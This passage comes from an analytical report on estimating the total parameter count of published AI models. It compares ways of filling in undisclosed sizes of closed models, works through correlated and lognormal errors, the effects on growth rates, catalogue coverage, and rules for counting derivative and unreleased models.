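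Epoch AI's database has a parameter count for 2,377 of its 3,731 models, so the same scaling would raise its total by 57%. This is accurate only if the other 1,354 models have the same mean size as those 2,377. They probably include many small academic models and some of the largest commercial ones, so the true correction could be much smaller or much larger.

### Ways to fill a gap

This section compares the options on the same seven closed models: OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, xAI's Grok 3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The set excludes Grok 4 because it shares Grok 3's base model.

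| Option | What it assumes | Result for the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the model | It has no parameters | 0 |
| Use the yearly median | It is as large as a typical disclosed model of its year | 7.7 trillion |
| Regress on date and compute | It follows the same trend as disclosed models | Depends on uncertain compute figures |
| Use a model-specific estimate | A method that works on open-weight models also works on closed ones | 8–24 trillion |
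| Multiple imputation | The chosen spread of sizes is right, and so are the links between errors | A range, such as 11–62 trillion |
| Report only bounds | Each bound is correct | At least 0.5 trillion for two of the seven |

The yearly median looks reasonable here only because the 20 disclosed models are very large, with medians of 180 billion parameters for 2023, 538 billion for 2024, 1 trillion for 2025 and 2 trillion for 2026. With the 2025 median for Hugging Face downloads instead, which is 406 million parameters, all seven closed models together would add less than 3 billion. A median is also the wrong kind of average for estimating a sum, because it does not depend on how large the largest models are.

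Regression predicts a model's size from its release date and training compute, using a line fitted to models with disclosed sizes. But only 38% of the models in Epoch AI's database have a compute figure, and for closed models that figure is often an estimate too. For GPT-4, Epoch AI used secondhand reports to estimate the training time and hardware. Other compute figures are estimates based on benchmark scores. Even accurate compute figures would not be enough to determine a model's total size, which also depends on sparsity.

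Model-specific estimates use evidence about the model itself, such as its speed or its knowledge of obscure facts. They are the only option in the table that can detect an unusually large model from its behaviour. However, researchers calibrate them on open-weight models, which may differ from closed ones in their training data or in how often they refuse to answer.

Multiple imputation carries the uncertainty about missing sizes through to the total. A program draws a possible size for each model whose size is undisclosed, adds up all the sizes, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the totals gives a range. The method does not correct a biased estimate, because every draw comes from a distribution that someone chose.

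Using bounds requires the fewest assumptions but gives the least information. Nikolić's lower bounds for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6 add up to only about 0.5 trillion parameters, and the highest for any OpenAI model is 217 billion, for GPT-5.3-chat. These figures rule out very low estimates, but no comparable method gives an upper bound, and the upper end affects the total most.

### Estimates from different methods

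The next table sets the estimates for four closed models side by side, in trillions of parameters, with ranges in brackets where the source gives one:

| Source | GPT-4o | Grok 3 | Grok 4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's statement (Musk) | None | 3 | 3 | None |
| Thompson's estimate | 0.2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Speed and price (Erdil) | 0.2 (0.1–0.4) | – | – | – |
| Factual recall, first version | 0.72 (0.24–2.1) | 2.1 (0.7–6.3) | 3.2 (1.1–9.4) | 9.7 (3.2–28.7) |
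| Factual recall, replication | – | – | – | 1.5 (0.26–8.3) |
| Factual recall, revision | 0.39 (0.12–1.2) | 2.1 (0.6–6.6) | 2.0 (0.6–6.3) | 4.7 (1.5–15.1) |
| Famous texts (lower bound) | 0.11 | – | – | – |

The highest central estimate for GPT-4o is 3.6 times the lowest, a difference of about half a trillion parameters. For GPT-5.5, the highest is 6.5 times the lowest, a difference of more than 8 trillion. Knowing the size of GPT-5.5 would therefore improve a cumulative total much more than knowing the size of GPT-4o, which would barely help.

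Only the two Grok models in the table have a stated size to compare with Thompson's estimates. By July 2025 he had estimated 3 trillion parameters for both, four months before Musk gave the same number. This is a good result for his method, but it is closer to one success than two, because he already knew from xAI that Grok 4 was Grok 3 with further training. His estimate for GPT-5 has been much less stable, rising tenfold within about six months.

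Thompson gives an estimate a higher confidence grade when several independent signals agree on it. For Claude Opus 4.6, he lists a match between his estimate of about 5 trillion parameters and the 5.3 trillion in Li's first version. Li's revision lowers the estimate to 1.6 trillion, so the two no longer agree. Thompson also supports his figure for o1 with Erdil's estimate of 200 billion, but that estimate was for GPT-4o, a different OpenAI model.

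### A sum over seven closed models

The first version of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* gave an estimate for each of the seven models. The table compares them with two later sets, again in trillions:

| Model | First version | Replication's method | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.8 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.2 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Grok 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
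| GPT-5 | 4.1 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| Sum | 24 | 8 | 14 |

In the first version, GPT-5.5 makes up 41% of the sum. Each estimate's 90% interval extends by a factor of about 3 in either direction. The sum would be about 8 trillion parameters if every model were at the bottom of its interval, and about 70 trillion if every model were at the top.

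The first version also used the higher of two scores for models tested both with and without extended reasoning, which tends to push estimates up because the scores are noisy. Without extended reasoning, the estimates are 8.8 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and 2.4 trillion for Claude Opus 4.6. Using these estimates would lower the sum from 24 to 20 trillion.

Benjamin and Lawrence, who re-ran Li's code, tabulated corrected estimates for three of the seven models: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. The other four figures in the replication column come from applying their scoring rule (one point off for each wrong answer, with negative scores counted in full) to the detailed results in Li's revision. As a check, the same calculation gives 1.4 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6, matching their estimate, and 1.5 trillion for GPT-5, slightly above their 1.3 trillion.

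With these figures, the sum falls to 8 trillion, a third of the original, and GPT-5.5's share falls to 19%. The lower sum is no more certain than the original. Benjamin and Lawrence's intervals extend by a factor of 5.7 in either direction, so the sum could be anywhere from 1.4 to 44 trillion if all the errors are in the same direction.

The 20 models with disclosed sizes total 17 trillion parameters. Adding the seven closed models would raise that to 25 trillion with the replication's figures, 31 trillion with the revision's and 41 trillion with the first version's.

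### Why the errors do not cancel

Adding up many uncertain numbers often gives a fairly certain total, because overestimates offset underestimates. This works only if the errors are independent. To see how much it matters, split the error in each estimate into two parts:

$$\ln N_i=\ln\hat N_i+u+v_i$$

Here $\hat N_i$ is the estimate for model $i$ and $N_i$ its true size. The error $u$ is the same for every model, while $v_i$ affects only model $i$. Assuming that the errors are normally distributed on this logarithmic scale, the sum of 24 trillion has roughly these 90% ranges:

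| Share of the error variance that all models have in common | Range for the sum |
|---|---|
| None | 15–51 trillion |
| Half | 11–62 trillion |
| All | 8–70 trillion |

Even if the errors are fully independent, the range is wide because the largest models make up most of the total. The total is about as uncertain as the sum of four equally large models would be. If the errors were independent, adding more models would narrow the range, and with a hundred of equal size, the 90% range would be only about 12% either way. If half the error variance were shared across models, the range would still extend by a factor of 2.2 in each direction, however many models were added.

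Estimates from a single calibration line share much of their error, since Li converts every score into a size with the same slope and intercept. The dispute over negative scores is an example. When the code raised negative tier scores to zero, models below 1 billion parameters scored about 0.05 on average and those above 500 billion about 0.57. When Benjamin and Lawrence counted negative scores in full, the average fell to 0.51 for the large models and −0.39 for the small ones, which made the line about twice as steep.

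The small open-weight models are unrelated to GPT-5.5, but they help set the slope used to estimate its size. Together with the removal of ambiguous questions, the change cut the estimate for GPT-5 by 67%, for Claude Opus 4.6 by 73% and for GPT-5.5 by 85%. A few estimates rose, such as Grok 4.20's from 0.54 to 0.77 trillion parameters, but not nearly enough to offset these cuts. The new sum of 8 trillion is at the very bottom of the range for fully shared errors and far outside the range for independent errors.

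Some scoring choices do produce errors that offset one another. The revised *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* reports how the estimates for four closed models change with the penalty for a wrong answer, in trillions of parameters and with negative tier scores raised to zero:

| Points lost per wrong answer | GPT-5.5 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
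| 0 | 5.3 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 11.5 |
| 0.25 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 11.3 |
| 0.5 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 5.7 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 12.9 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 14.0 |

The estimates for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-4.1 move in opposite directions, and the sum changes by less than a quarter. The choice of penalty therefore matters a lot when comparing Anthropic with OpenAI, but matters little for a total that includes both.

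Closed models may also differ as a group from the open-weight models used to fit the calibration line. Google Research's *Empty shelves or lost keys?* tested 13 language models, with eight answers per model for each fact and task. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly. With extended reasoning they still missed 11–12%. The calibration line allows for the usual gap between storage and recall among open-weight models. If the gap is typically larger in closed models, the line underestimates all their sizes, by about half if the extra gap lowers their scores by five percentage points.

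Li had to extrapolate the line above 1.6 trillion parameters. Two larger open-weight models, Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) and Qwen3.8 (2.4 trillion), have come out since the revision's data ended in June 2026. Running the test on them would show whether the line is accurate up to nearly 3 trillion. If it is too high or too low there, all the largest estimates would need correcting in the same direction.

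### Why central guesses add up to too little

Guesses that are too high as often as they are too low can still give a sum that is too low. Suppose a model is equally likely to be ten times larger or ten times smaller than a guess of 1 trillion parameters. The average of those two sizes, 10 trillion and 0.1 trillion, is about 5 trillion. The guess can inflate the sum by at most 1 trillion, but it can leave out many times that.

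Estimates of model size usually have errors of this kind, which extend by a factor in each direction and not by a fixed amount. If the logarithm of the size is normally distributed, the size itself has a lognormal distribution. The central guess is then the median, and the mean is higher. For a 90% interval that extends by a factor $f$ either way,

$$\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{median}}=e^{\sigma^2/2},\qquad \sigma=\frac{\ln f}{1.645}$$

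The number 1.645 appears because 90% of a normal distribution is within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre. Epoch AI's three confidence grades correspond to factors of 3, 10 and 31:

| Grade | 90% interval for a guess of 1 trillion | Mean size |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.33–3 trillion | 1.25 trillion |
| Likely | 0.1–10 trillion | 2.7 trillion |
| Speculative | 0.03–31 trillion | 8.8 trillion |

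The last figure deserves suspicion. Half of that mean comes from the 2% chance that the model has more than 78 trillion parameters, which no company could have served at normal speed on the hardware of 2026. Nesov's estimate of the memory limit for that year's common server racks was about 27 trillion. Ruling out anything larger lowers the mean from 8.8 to 2.9 trillion. For very uncertain models, a sensible upper limit therefore matters more than the exact central guess. (Epoch AI's grades often describe the uncertainty in compute, so using them for parameter counts would usually overcorrect.)

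For the seven closed models the correction is more modest:

| Estimates | Factor $f$ | Sum of central guesses | Expected sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 3 | 24 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Replication | 5.7 | 8 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Revision | 3.2 | 14 trillion | 18 trillion |

The correction is the same whether the errors are independent or shared, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. It narrows the difference between the results from threefold to about twofold, because the replication has the lowest guesses and the widest intervals, and wider intervals raise the mean. A less precise method can therefore give a higher expected total than a more precise one with the same central guesses.

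A forecaster who wants the median total rather than the mean needs a smaller correction or none. The median of the first version's sum is still 24 trillion if all the models share the same error, and about 28 trillion if their errors are independent.

### The effect on growth rates

An error in the total does not always distort its growth. Let $O$ be the sum of the disclosed sizes, $S$ the true total and $c=O/S$ the share of all parameters that developers have disclosed. Between two dates,

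$$\frac{S_2}{S_1}=\frac{O_2}{O_1}\times\frac{c_1}{c_2}$$

If the disclosed share stays at 50%, the disclosed total is half the true total at both dates, and its growth rate is correct. If the share falls, the disclosed total grows more slowly than the true total. For example, if the share falls from 100% to 40% over three years, the true total's growth factor for that period is 2.5 times the disclosed total's. The cube root of 2.5 is 1.36, so the true annual growth factor is 1.36 times the disclosed one. If the disclosed total doubled every year, the true total grew 2.7-fold a year, doubling about every eight months. If the disclosed total did not grow at all, the true total grew 36% a year.

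Something similar happened after GPT-4. The next table starts at the end of 2022 and assumes that developers had disclosed all the large models up to then. It then adds the five closed models from the list that came out by the end of 2025:

| Sizes used for the five closed models | Total, end of 2022 | Total, end of 2025 | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (disclosed models only) | 6.0 trillion | 9.3 trillion | 16% | 4.8 years |
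| Replication's method | 6.0 trillion | 14.2 trillion | 33% | 2.4 years |
| Revision | 6.0 trillion | 17.4 trillion | 42% | 2.0 years |
| First version | 6.0 trillion | 18.1 trillion | 44% | 1.9 years |

Leaving out the closed models more than halves the growth rate. Switching between the three sets of estimates changes it much less, even though they differ by trillions of parameters. For measuring growth over these years, including the closed models with rough size estimates is far better than leaving them out until accurate sizes are available.

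It is less clear whether filling in missing sizes raises or lowers the growth estimate for 2026, when developers released several open-weight models with more than a trillion parameters. The disclosed total grew by a factor of 1.84 that year. Adding all seven closed models changes that factor to 1.75 with the replication's figures, 1.81 with the revision's and 2.26 with the first version's. Only two of the seven, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, date from 2026, so adding other closed models from that year would raise all three factors.

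A method whose errors change over time can also create a false trend. The revised *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* gives 0.89 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.3 trillion for 4.6, 0.54 trillion for 4.7 and 0.24 trillion for 4.8, all without extended reasoning. Read literally, these estimates would mean that Anthropic's main model shrank by more than 80% in two releases. Li attributes the decline to more frequent refusals. If other developers' models also become more cautious, this method will increasingly underestimate their sizes, and the total will seem to grow more slowly than it does.

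## How coverage and counting rules change the total

Filling in missing sizes only helps with models that are already in the dataset. The dataset may lack other models, which makes the total too low. It may also include models that a particular total should leave out, such as fine-tuned copies. Collecting more data can add the missing models, but whether to count a copy depends on what the total is for.

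### What Epoch AI's data leave out

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number of notable models above various levels of training compute by extrapolating from those with compute estimates. It reports that in May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably taken more than $10^{23}$ FLOP to train, which is about 1/380 of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B. Only 156 of the 324 counted as notable, and only 84 of those had a compute estimate. The true number of published models could therefore be four times as high as projected, or more, at compute levels well below those of the largest training runs.

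That factor of four is 324 divided by 84, and it overstates the gap for a parameter total. Nearly half of the 156 notable models dropped out only because they had no compute estimate, but their sizes may still be known. Comparing 324 with 156 gives a factor of about two. Using Epoch AI's full database instead of the notable models can avoid much of that remaining gap. In late November 2026, Epoch AI had 521 entries marked as possibly above $10^{23}$ FLOP.

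Leaving out half the models also doesn't remove half the parameters. A run of $10^{23}$ FLOP produces a dense model of about 9 billion parameters at 200 tokens per parameter, or 29 billion at 20. If the 168 models that weren't notable were all of that size, they would add 1.5 to 5 trillion parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion on its own. (The 168 would add more if many of them are sparse or well above the threshold.)

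Coverage should be best near the compute frontier, because the most expensive models usually qualify as notable right away. But a sparse model can have a huge parameter count without being near that frontier. Alibaba's M6, for example, has 10 trillion parameters and was trained on 512 chips for 10 days. Even if those chips were A100s, NVIDIA's best at the time, running at 40% of peak speed throughout, training would have used only about $5.5\times10^{22}$ FLOP, so a list of models above $10^{23}$ FLOP would omit it.

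### Why recent years look thin

Databases also fill up slowly. The number of notable models with known training compute has fallen slightly since 2021. Epoch AI thinks incomplete data coverage explains most of the decline, but doesn't rule out that part of it is real. A small model may need years to gain enough citations or users to qualify as notable. Leading developers have also published fewer training details, which makes compute harder to estimate.

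A lag in adding models to a database can make a constant release rate look like a decline. Suppose developers release 100 models in each of two years, and a database includes 95 from the first year but only 70 from the second. Releases would appear to have fallen by 26%.

Correcting for reporting lag makes a large difference to forecasts. Epoch AI's median scenario extends the 18% annual growth in recorded models since 2010 and projects 162 new notable models in 2030. Its aggressive scenario treats the whole fall since 2021 as reporting lag, so it extends the 25% annual growth from 2010 to 2021 and projects 310.

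The lag matters less for a parameter total because Epoch AI adds the most prominent releases quickly, though a very large model from a little-known developer may be added late. Researchers can compare two years fairly by using old copies of the database to compare the 2025 models recorded by the end of 2025 with the 2026 models recorded by the end of 2026. This works as long as the search methods haven't changed.

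### One giant or a thousand small models

The 20 large models with disclosed sizes add up to about 17 trillion parameters. Adding a thousand missing models of 400 million parameters each would raise that total by 0.4 trillion, or 2%, while leaving out Kimi K3 would lower it by 16%. A check for omissions in a list of a few thousand models should therefore start with the largest ones.

Training compute is similarly concentrated. In Epoch AI's median scenario, all the models together use about five times as much compute as the largest single run, so leaving out one model could omit up to about a fifth of the total.

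### What two catalogues both miss

Researchers can use the overlap between two catalogues to estimate how many models are missing from both. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They mark and release one catch, then check what share of a later catch is marked.

Suppose catalogue A lists 1,000 models, catalogue B lists 500, and 400 are in both. Catalogue A contains 80% of B's models. If B is a fair sample of all models, A contains about 80% of all models too, which means there are about 1,250. In general, for lists of $n_A$ and $n_B$ models with $m$ in common, the estimated number of models is

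$$\hat M=\frac{n_A\,n_B}{m}$$

The two catalogues contain 1,100 different models between them, so by this estimate both miss 150.

The estimate is right only if being in one catalogue doesn't make a model more likely to be in the other. Real catalogues break this condition because other compilers can read the same news and announcements as Epoch staff, and because compilers tend to favour famous models. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a list of 817 open-weight models, is meant to include "the models that matter". Both practices increase the overlap, $m$, which makes the estimate too low.

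The error can be large. The next table shows an invented case with the same lists of 1,000 and 500 and the same overlap of 400, but with three times as many models in existence:

| | Famous models | Obscure models | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| In existence | 500 | 3,250 | 3,750 |
| In catalogue A | 480 | 520 | 1,000 |
| In catalogue B | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| In both | 384 | 16 | 400 |
| Estimate from the overlap | 500 | 3,250 | 1,250 |

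Here the formula gives the right answer for each group but not for the two combined, so a researcher could split the lists by downloads or citations and estimate each part separately. The estimate for the obscure group would still be weak, because it depends on only 16 shared models. With 10 shared models instead, it would rise from 3,250 to 5,200.

Missed matches, by contrast, raise the estimate. They can occur when two catalogues give one model different names, or when one lists five versions of a model and the other lists only one. If the researcher fails to match 50 of the 400 shared models, the estimate rises from 1,250 to about 1,430. The catalogues must also cover the same kind of model. Comparing Epoch AI's database with *Artifacts Hub* provides no information about missing closed models, because *Artifacts Hub* excludes closed models.

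The number of missing models does not show how many parameters are missing. In the invented case, both catalogues miss 2,646 obscure models and 4 famous ones. The obscure models would add 1.1 trillion parameters at 400 million each, while the famous ones would add 2 trillion at 500 billion each. For a cumulative total, it is more useful to check what share of B's parameters A includes. If A has 80% of B's models but 99% of their parameters, its gaps probably have little effect on the total.

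### A total for the whole Hub

Small models affect the total when there are millions of them. In late October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models on the Hub. Only about 42,000 models of 406 million parameters each, the median size of a download in 2025, would together match the 17 trillion parameters of the curated series.

Multiplying the number of models on the Hub by their mean size would give a total for the whole site. The right mean is that of all the models people have created, with each counted once. The means from Longpre and colleagues are for downloads of popular models, so they are only a rough substitute:

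| Assumed mean size | Where the figure comes from | Total for the Hub | Multiple of the curated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 406 million | Median download, 2025 | 1.3 quadrillion | 76 |
| 827 million | Mean download, 2023 | 2.6 quadrillion | 155 |
| 1.76 billion | Mean download, 2024 | 5.6 quadrillion | 330 |
| 20.8 billion | Mean download, 2025 | 66 quadrillion | 3,900 |

The last row is probably far too high for the Hub as a whole, even though created models are larger on average than downloaded ones. About half of the repositories that Wu and colleagues examined were too small to hold more than about 157 million parameters, so the other half would have to average more than 40 billion for the overall mean to reach 20.8 billion.

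Many uploads are also adapters, which contain only a small addition to a base model. A common kind leaves a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights unchanged and adds the product of two thin grids, one of 4,096 by 16 and one of 16 by 4,096. The thin grids have about 131,000 parameters, or 0.8% of the original grid's 16.8 million. Hugging Face ranks Qwen, Google, Black Forest Labs (an image-model developer) and Meta highest by number of derivatives. Together they have 286,897, of which 64% are adapters. If adapters were equally common across the Hub and the remaining models averaged 1 billion parameters, the Hub would hold about 1.1 quadrillion parameters, near the lowest row of the table.

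A few quadrillion is therefore a reasonable but very uncertain guess. We can be much more confident that the Hub's total exceeds the curated one. The same table lists 28,908 fine-tuned and 9,564 compressed versions of Qwen models. Even if each were only as large as Qwen 2.5 0.5B, together they would hold 19 trillion parameters, more than the 20 large models combined.

A total that counts every model on the Hugging Face Hub mainly measures how much people upload. According to AI World's *Hugging Face's two million models and counting* (2025), the Hub took more than 1,000 days from March 2022 to reach its first million models and only 335 more to reach its second. If the mean model size had stayed the same, the total would have doubled over those 335 days even if nobody had pretrained anything new.

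### Which copies count

Counting copies of a model separately can greatly increase the total, as the Hub's front page of trending models shows. In late October, 27 of the 30 models on that page had a stated size, and these sizes added up to 3.2 trillion parameters. They included DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, with 763 billion, and three altered copies of it, shown at 763, 748 and 197 billion. The smallest is a compressed copy, so its figure may be a misreading of the file. The original and its copies made up 77% of the page's total, and counting the model once would cut that total to 1.5 trillion.

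The number of derivatives is itself uncertain. In August 2026, Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000. In a report from the same month, quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 on the Hub, with roughly 180 to 210 more added each day. Alibaba may have included models on other sites, or models that merely mention Qwen in their tags.

Curated databases contain fewer copies but have the same problem. In Epoch AI's database, 709 entries (19%) name a base model. Deleting them all would make the total slightly too low, because deleting a fine-tuned model whose base model isn't listed removes a pretraining run from the count. Grouping the entries by base model and counting each group once is safer. A blank base-model field is also weak evidence that a model is new, because developers of closed models often don't say what they started from.

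### One small catalogue under five rules

The following six models are enough to show the effect of each rule. Sizes are in billions of parameters:

| Model | Total | Active | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 37 | Base model |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 | 37 | Further-trained version of V3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | 405 | Largest of its family |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 70 | Smaller size |
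| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 8 | Smaller size |
| GLaM | 1,200 | 97 | Described in a paper but never released |

Each row of the next table adds one restriction to the row above it:

| Rule | Sum |
|---|---|
| Count every model | 3,025 billion |
| Count base models only | 2,354 billion |
| Count only the largest size in each family | 2,276 billion |
| Leave out unreleased models | 1,076 billion |
| Count active instead of total parameters | 442 billion |

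The highest sum is almost seven times the lowest. Every size in the table is known, so better data would not narrow that range.

DeepSeek-V3 and R1 are the clearest example of why a count needs a rule for derivative models. Epoch AI counts the two as one model in its projections, partly because post-trained versions are numerous and hard to track, but acknowledges that some could be significant in their own right. R1 was significant, judging by its downloads. Even so, a total meant to track how much developers build should count the pair once, because otherwise a company could add 671 billion parameters with a few days of fine-tuning.

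The rule also affects growth rates. Counting R1 separately would raise the number of parameters the series adds for 2025 from 2.0 to 2.7 trillion. Listing successive versions, as Thompson does, would have a larger effect. His ten later entries built on V3 would add 6.9 trillion parameters, or 40% of the series' present total.

Counting every size in a model family, rather than only the largest, changes the total much less. The two smaller Llama models add only 78 billion parameters to the largest model's 405 billion. If each model is a quarter the size of the next one up, the smaller ones together add less than a third of the largest model's parameter count, because 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ... approaches 1/3. Each size usually has its own pretraining run, so there is a good case for counting them all. This rule affects the number of models far more than the number of parameters. Alibaba alone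 has released more than 460 Qwen models, according to Fortune.

Unreleased models are harder to handle because "published" can reasonably mean either that a developer described a model or that people can use it. Restricting the 20-model series to released models would remove GLaM and lower the total from 17.1 trillion parameters to at most 15.9 trillion. The number of parameters added for 2021 would fall by at least 24%. Anyone reporting a total should therefore say which meaning they used.

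Released models are the better choice for a total meant to describe what is available. Including unreleased models still doesn't give a full count of what companies have trained, because it adds only those the companies chose to announce. Epoch AI thinks the largest models of any period are usually public knowledge. But if companies keep large models private and use them only to train smaller ones, as Erdil suspected they did in 2024, some of the models that would matter most to the total are not publicly known.

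Counting only active parameters reduces the sum for the remaining models from 1,076 billion to 442 billion. DeepSeek-V3's share falls from 62% to 8%, so it is no longer the largest contributor.
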